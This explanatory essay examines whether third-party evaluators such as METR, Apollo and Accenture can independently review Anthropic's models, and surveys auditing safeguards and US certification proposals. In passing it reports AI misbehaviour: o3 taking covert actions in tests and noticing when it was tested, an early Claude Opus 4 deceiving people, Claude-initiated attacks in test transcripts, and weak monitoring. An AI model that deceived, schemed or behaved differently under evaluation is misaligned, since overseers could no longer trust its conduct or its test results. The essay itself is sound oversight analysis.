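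Apollo Research began in London in 2023 on charitable grants. It specialises in studying scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. In 2025 it helped OpenAI develop a way to train models to reason about a set of rules against deception before they act. The two organisations then tested the training on scenarios that Apollo had helped to build. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% afterwards. But the trained models also noticed more often that they were being tested, and the researchers warned that this might explain part of the improvement. Apollo was assessing a remedy it had worked on, and it still pointed out the best reason to doubt the result.

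Apollo has also judged a developer's model very unfavourably. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even inside the company, because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and released a later version, which Anthropic itself judged to be much better.

Accenture is a commercial company, and evaluation is a tiny part of what it sells. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists it as one of Anthropic's evaluators, along with METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 staff to use Claude.

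Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold equity in it or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic. But a damaging finding about Claude would embarrass Accenture in front of every client it had advised to use the model. The rule doesn't exclude evaluators that would earn more if the developer did well but don't depend on it.

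METR has no such business, but its staff know Anthropic's staff well. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audited would normally count as conflicted. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under such rules. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check. METR's reviews of Anthropic that autumn tested this conclusion.

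### The October 2026 review

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are safe enough to use. In the August 2026 report, which covered the period to 15 July, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. METR's task was to judge whether Anthropic had adequately supported its argument.

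In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its method, but kept all its conclusions.

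METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That reasoning stops applying once Anthropic builds a model that is capable enough. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

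After reading the unpublished examples, METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So access helped METR find a problem, which it reported without including the examples.

METR had already advised Anthropic on its monitoring through the attacks METR described in March. If giving that advice had made METR lenient, it would probably have been less critical of the monitoring in October. But the attacker had only exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's system, not designed it, so METR had little work of its own to defend.

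The review shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer that can veto the review. It is weaker evidence about close relationships, because reading an internal document is very different from working beside the people who wrote it. Published reviews also contain only the criticism that developers have tolerated, and the public might never hear of a harsher review that a developer vetoed.

If a developer decides what an evaluator examines, the evaluator can be severe about all of it and still miss the worst problem. The Next Web argues that the most serious disclosure in the August report concerned chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has filters to stop its models from helping people build such weapons, but the filters were off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. METR's October review dealt only with misalignment, so its verdict does not cover that lapse.

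### Reviewing the version that followed the advice

METR's earlier reviews show how it handles self-review. In May 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the claim but thought Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

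METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own earlier tests of the model, so this is a mild case of self-review.

METR recommended a larger survey with better questions, and Anthropic prepared changes to its report. METR then reviewed the revised case too, so it had to judge changes that followed its own criticism. It published both reviews and told readers to rely on the first. In March, METR (2026) had also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

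Other evaluators could copy this practice with very little extra work. Anyone who compares the two reviews can see what the developer changed after reading the first one, and whether the evaluator softened its criticism.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

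Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison makes the evaluators seem more independent than they are, because a bank can't send its supervisors home. Even with legal powers, some of the New York supervisors deferred to the banks they oversaw. METR's team also works at Anthropic's desks and on its equipment, which is hard to reconcile with the company's rule against operational dependence.

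The closer access has not stopped METR from publishing findings that are awkward for Anthropic. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had shared a private version of its report and extensive other data for the review. METR also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down.

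That is evidence that an evaluator can be close to a developer and still criticize it, but it is a little weaker than it looks because the finding about speed was not all bad news for Anthropic. Amodei had been warning that AI was advancing too fast, and customers may admire a company that has doubled its pace. The finding about the threshold is better evidence because it suggested that Anthropic might have missed one of its own warning signs.

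METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

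Readers therefore know how much is missing but can't check METR's reasoning. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had worried in September that talk of "auditing" was premature. Researchers haven't settled on methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and developers don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Financial auditors can publish a short opinion because readers know which standards the auditors applied. Without such standards, the evidence is more useful to outsiders than the verdict, because other researchers can use it to develop better methods. If Cotra is right, METR's access can still be useful, but the redactions do more harm than they would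 in a mature field.

Preparing for an outside evaluator can also uncover problems before the evaluator starts work. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three attacks by Claude, which it disclosed in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that one outside partner had built all four tests, and that a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. That partner would be a poor judge of how serious the incidents were, for the same reason that AISI was a poor judge of its own precautions.

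### Rules the evaluators have written for themselves

*Frontier AI Auditing* contains the fullest set of safeguards for private evaluators. Several of its contributors work for METR or Apollo, two of the evaluators those safeguards would bind. They know the practical problems better than most people, but they also have an interest in safeguards that their own organisations could meet.

The paper recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships between auditors and developers. People who move between the two would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Developers could correct factual errors in a draft but should not unduly influence its conclusions.

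Experts who own shares in developers are a harder problem. Developers often pay staff partly in equity, so the people who know frontier models best may own a lot of it. Someone with £2 million in shares would lose £100,000 if a bad finding cut the share price by 5%. The paper's proposal would bar such a person only from leading the audit. They could still join the team and influence which tests it runs and which results it considers important.

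The paper also proposes four "assurance levels" that show how much an audit depends on the developer's word. At the first level, which the paper treats as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the fourth, which nobody can yet achieve, they could rule out any significant deception. Such a label would have helped readers of METR's October review, which supported a broad judgement about risk with evidence from a single internal document.

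AEF-1, a standard from a coalition called the AI Evaluator Forum, is more modest and sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. A common minimum gives evaluators some bargaining power. If METR alone refused to let developers veto its reviews, a developer could invite a more compliant evaluator, but it would have trouble finding a replacement if every respected evaluator refused. However, the standard is voluntary, and a developer with something to hide would prefer a firm that hasn't adopted it.

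### From attacker to certifier

An invented case shows how much each safeguard achieves. A developer pays a security firm £200,000 to attack a new model. The firm finds a universal jailbreak and recommends a filter, which the developer installs. Six months later, a large customer asks for a certificate that the model is safe. The developer offers the same firm £300,000 a year to test the filtered model and certify it.

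The firm would be judging its own recommendation, which creates a self-review threat. It wants to keep the annual fee (self-interest), its engineers know the developer's team (familiarity), and the developer can threaten to take the contract elsewhere (intimidation). If the firm has advertised the filter as a success, it faces an advocacy threat too.

The money alone could be a powerful influence. Suppose the contract should last five years, but refusing the first certificate would give the developer a 50% chance of leaving after the first year. The expected cost of refusing is then

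0.5 × 4 × £300,000 = £600,000,

or twice the fee for the year's work.

Disclosing the firm's earlier advice would warn the customer to be cautious, but the firm would still lose £600,000 on average by refusing the certificate.

Cooling-off periods that apply only to people who change jobs do nothing here, because the same firm did both pieces of work. A staff firewall would help a little, but the certifying engineers would still work for managers who wanted to keep the contract.

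A rule against certifying a system after advising on it, similar to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rule for American auditors, removes the self-review threat. But the developer still chooses and pays the new certifier, so that firm faces the same financial pressure. Because few firms are capable of testing frontier AI, the same two may also regularly certify filters that the other has advised on, and both may decide that it is wiser to be generous.

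Standard terms would reduce the financial pressure if they required the developer to tell customers when and why it replaced a certifier. If this cut the chance of the developer leaving from 50% to 10%, refusing the certificate would cost the certifier an average of £120,000. The pressure disappears only when someone other than the developer assigns and pays the certifier, as in the Gujarat experiment.

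Even then, the new certifier may use the same methods of attack as the first firm and so miss the same flaws. Secret retests by a second team with its own tests would help. The developer also still decides what to show the certifier, and to change that, the certifier would need a legal right of access.

### Who should choose the judge?

The three main American proposals would each take some control over private evaluators away from developers. They differ in who chooses the evaluator and who pays for a mistake.

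Under the most popular proposal, the state would set safety goals and license private verifiers, who would compete to certify developers against those goals. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who called it "regulatory markets", and describes model legislation from the non-profit Fathom. Supporters think private verifiers understand the technology better and can update their standards faster than agencies.

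The best objection to licensing private verifiers is that developers would typically still choose and pay them. Competition may then reward the most lenient verifier. A state could revoke a lax verifier's licence, but it would first have to detect the problem, and licensing private firms was proposed partly because the state's own officials knew too little. Competing verifiers would also be tempted to attract customers by coaching them to pass. A licence could forbid this, as European law does for notified bodies.

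The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job, so developers would no longer choose their own. This comes closest to the Gujarat reform, and it would remove the certifier's £600,000 problem. An assigned auditor could still advise the developer, but it could not expect to win the next contract by judging the developer leniently.

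Because the fee is opt-in, a developer could leave after a harsh audit, but Congress could fix that by making the fee compulsory. Direct government oversight of the clearinghouse is a harder problem. The Federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. An administration could influence which auditor a developer got, either to harm a developer it disliked or to help one it favoured. Random assignment would reduce this danger, but officials would still decide which auditors were eligible.

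AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a developer. Suppose an insurer covers up to £500 million of harm caused by a model, and estimates a 0.5% chance each year of paying in full. Its expected annual loss is £2.5 million. If a weak filter raises the chance to 2%, the expected loss is £10 million, so the insurer has good reason to test the filter and demand a better one.

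An insurer that tells a developer how to fix its filter and then sets the premium is both adviser and judge. American boiler insurers have combined inspection with advice since the nineteenth century. Unlike a certifier, an insurer pays the resulting claims if it overrates a repair it recommended. This gives it a strong reason to check the repair, though it may still misjudge it in good faith.

But insurance works badly for the largest disasters. If a model caused £50 billion of damage, the insurer in this example would pay 1% of it, so it would have little reason to look for very rare dangers that could cause far more damage than the policy covered. Insurers may also not want to cover AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. The AI Underwriting Company, where two of the paper's contributors work, does sell insurance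 for AI, though.

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays the evaluator | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | A pilot in Connecticut and a bill in Congress |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Participating companies, through a fee | A proposal |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, if it hires outside testers | The insurer, out of premiums | A proposal |

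None of the three is yet compulsory for frontier developers. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law enacted in spring 2026 that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers for a pilot lasting several years. Certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not shield it entirely. In California, SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private organisation's standards, but the bill failed. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

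In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. It would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but not to hire any. Developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, though this is not a statutory duty. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but cautions that it is still hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what people want to know.

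Connecticut's pilot could provide some of the missing evidence about verifiers that developers choose. From the start, the state could require each verifier to record any advice it gives a company, and have a second verifier retest a random sample of certified systems. It could then compare how often the retests confirmed the first verifier's certificates with and without prior advice. With at most five verifiers, the results might reflect differences between individual firms more than the general effect of advice. But a court that is about to give a certificate legal weight should still want to know whether the verifier also advised the developer.
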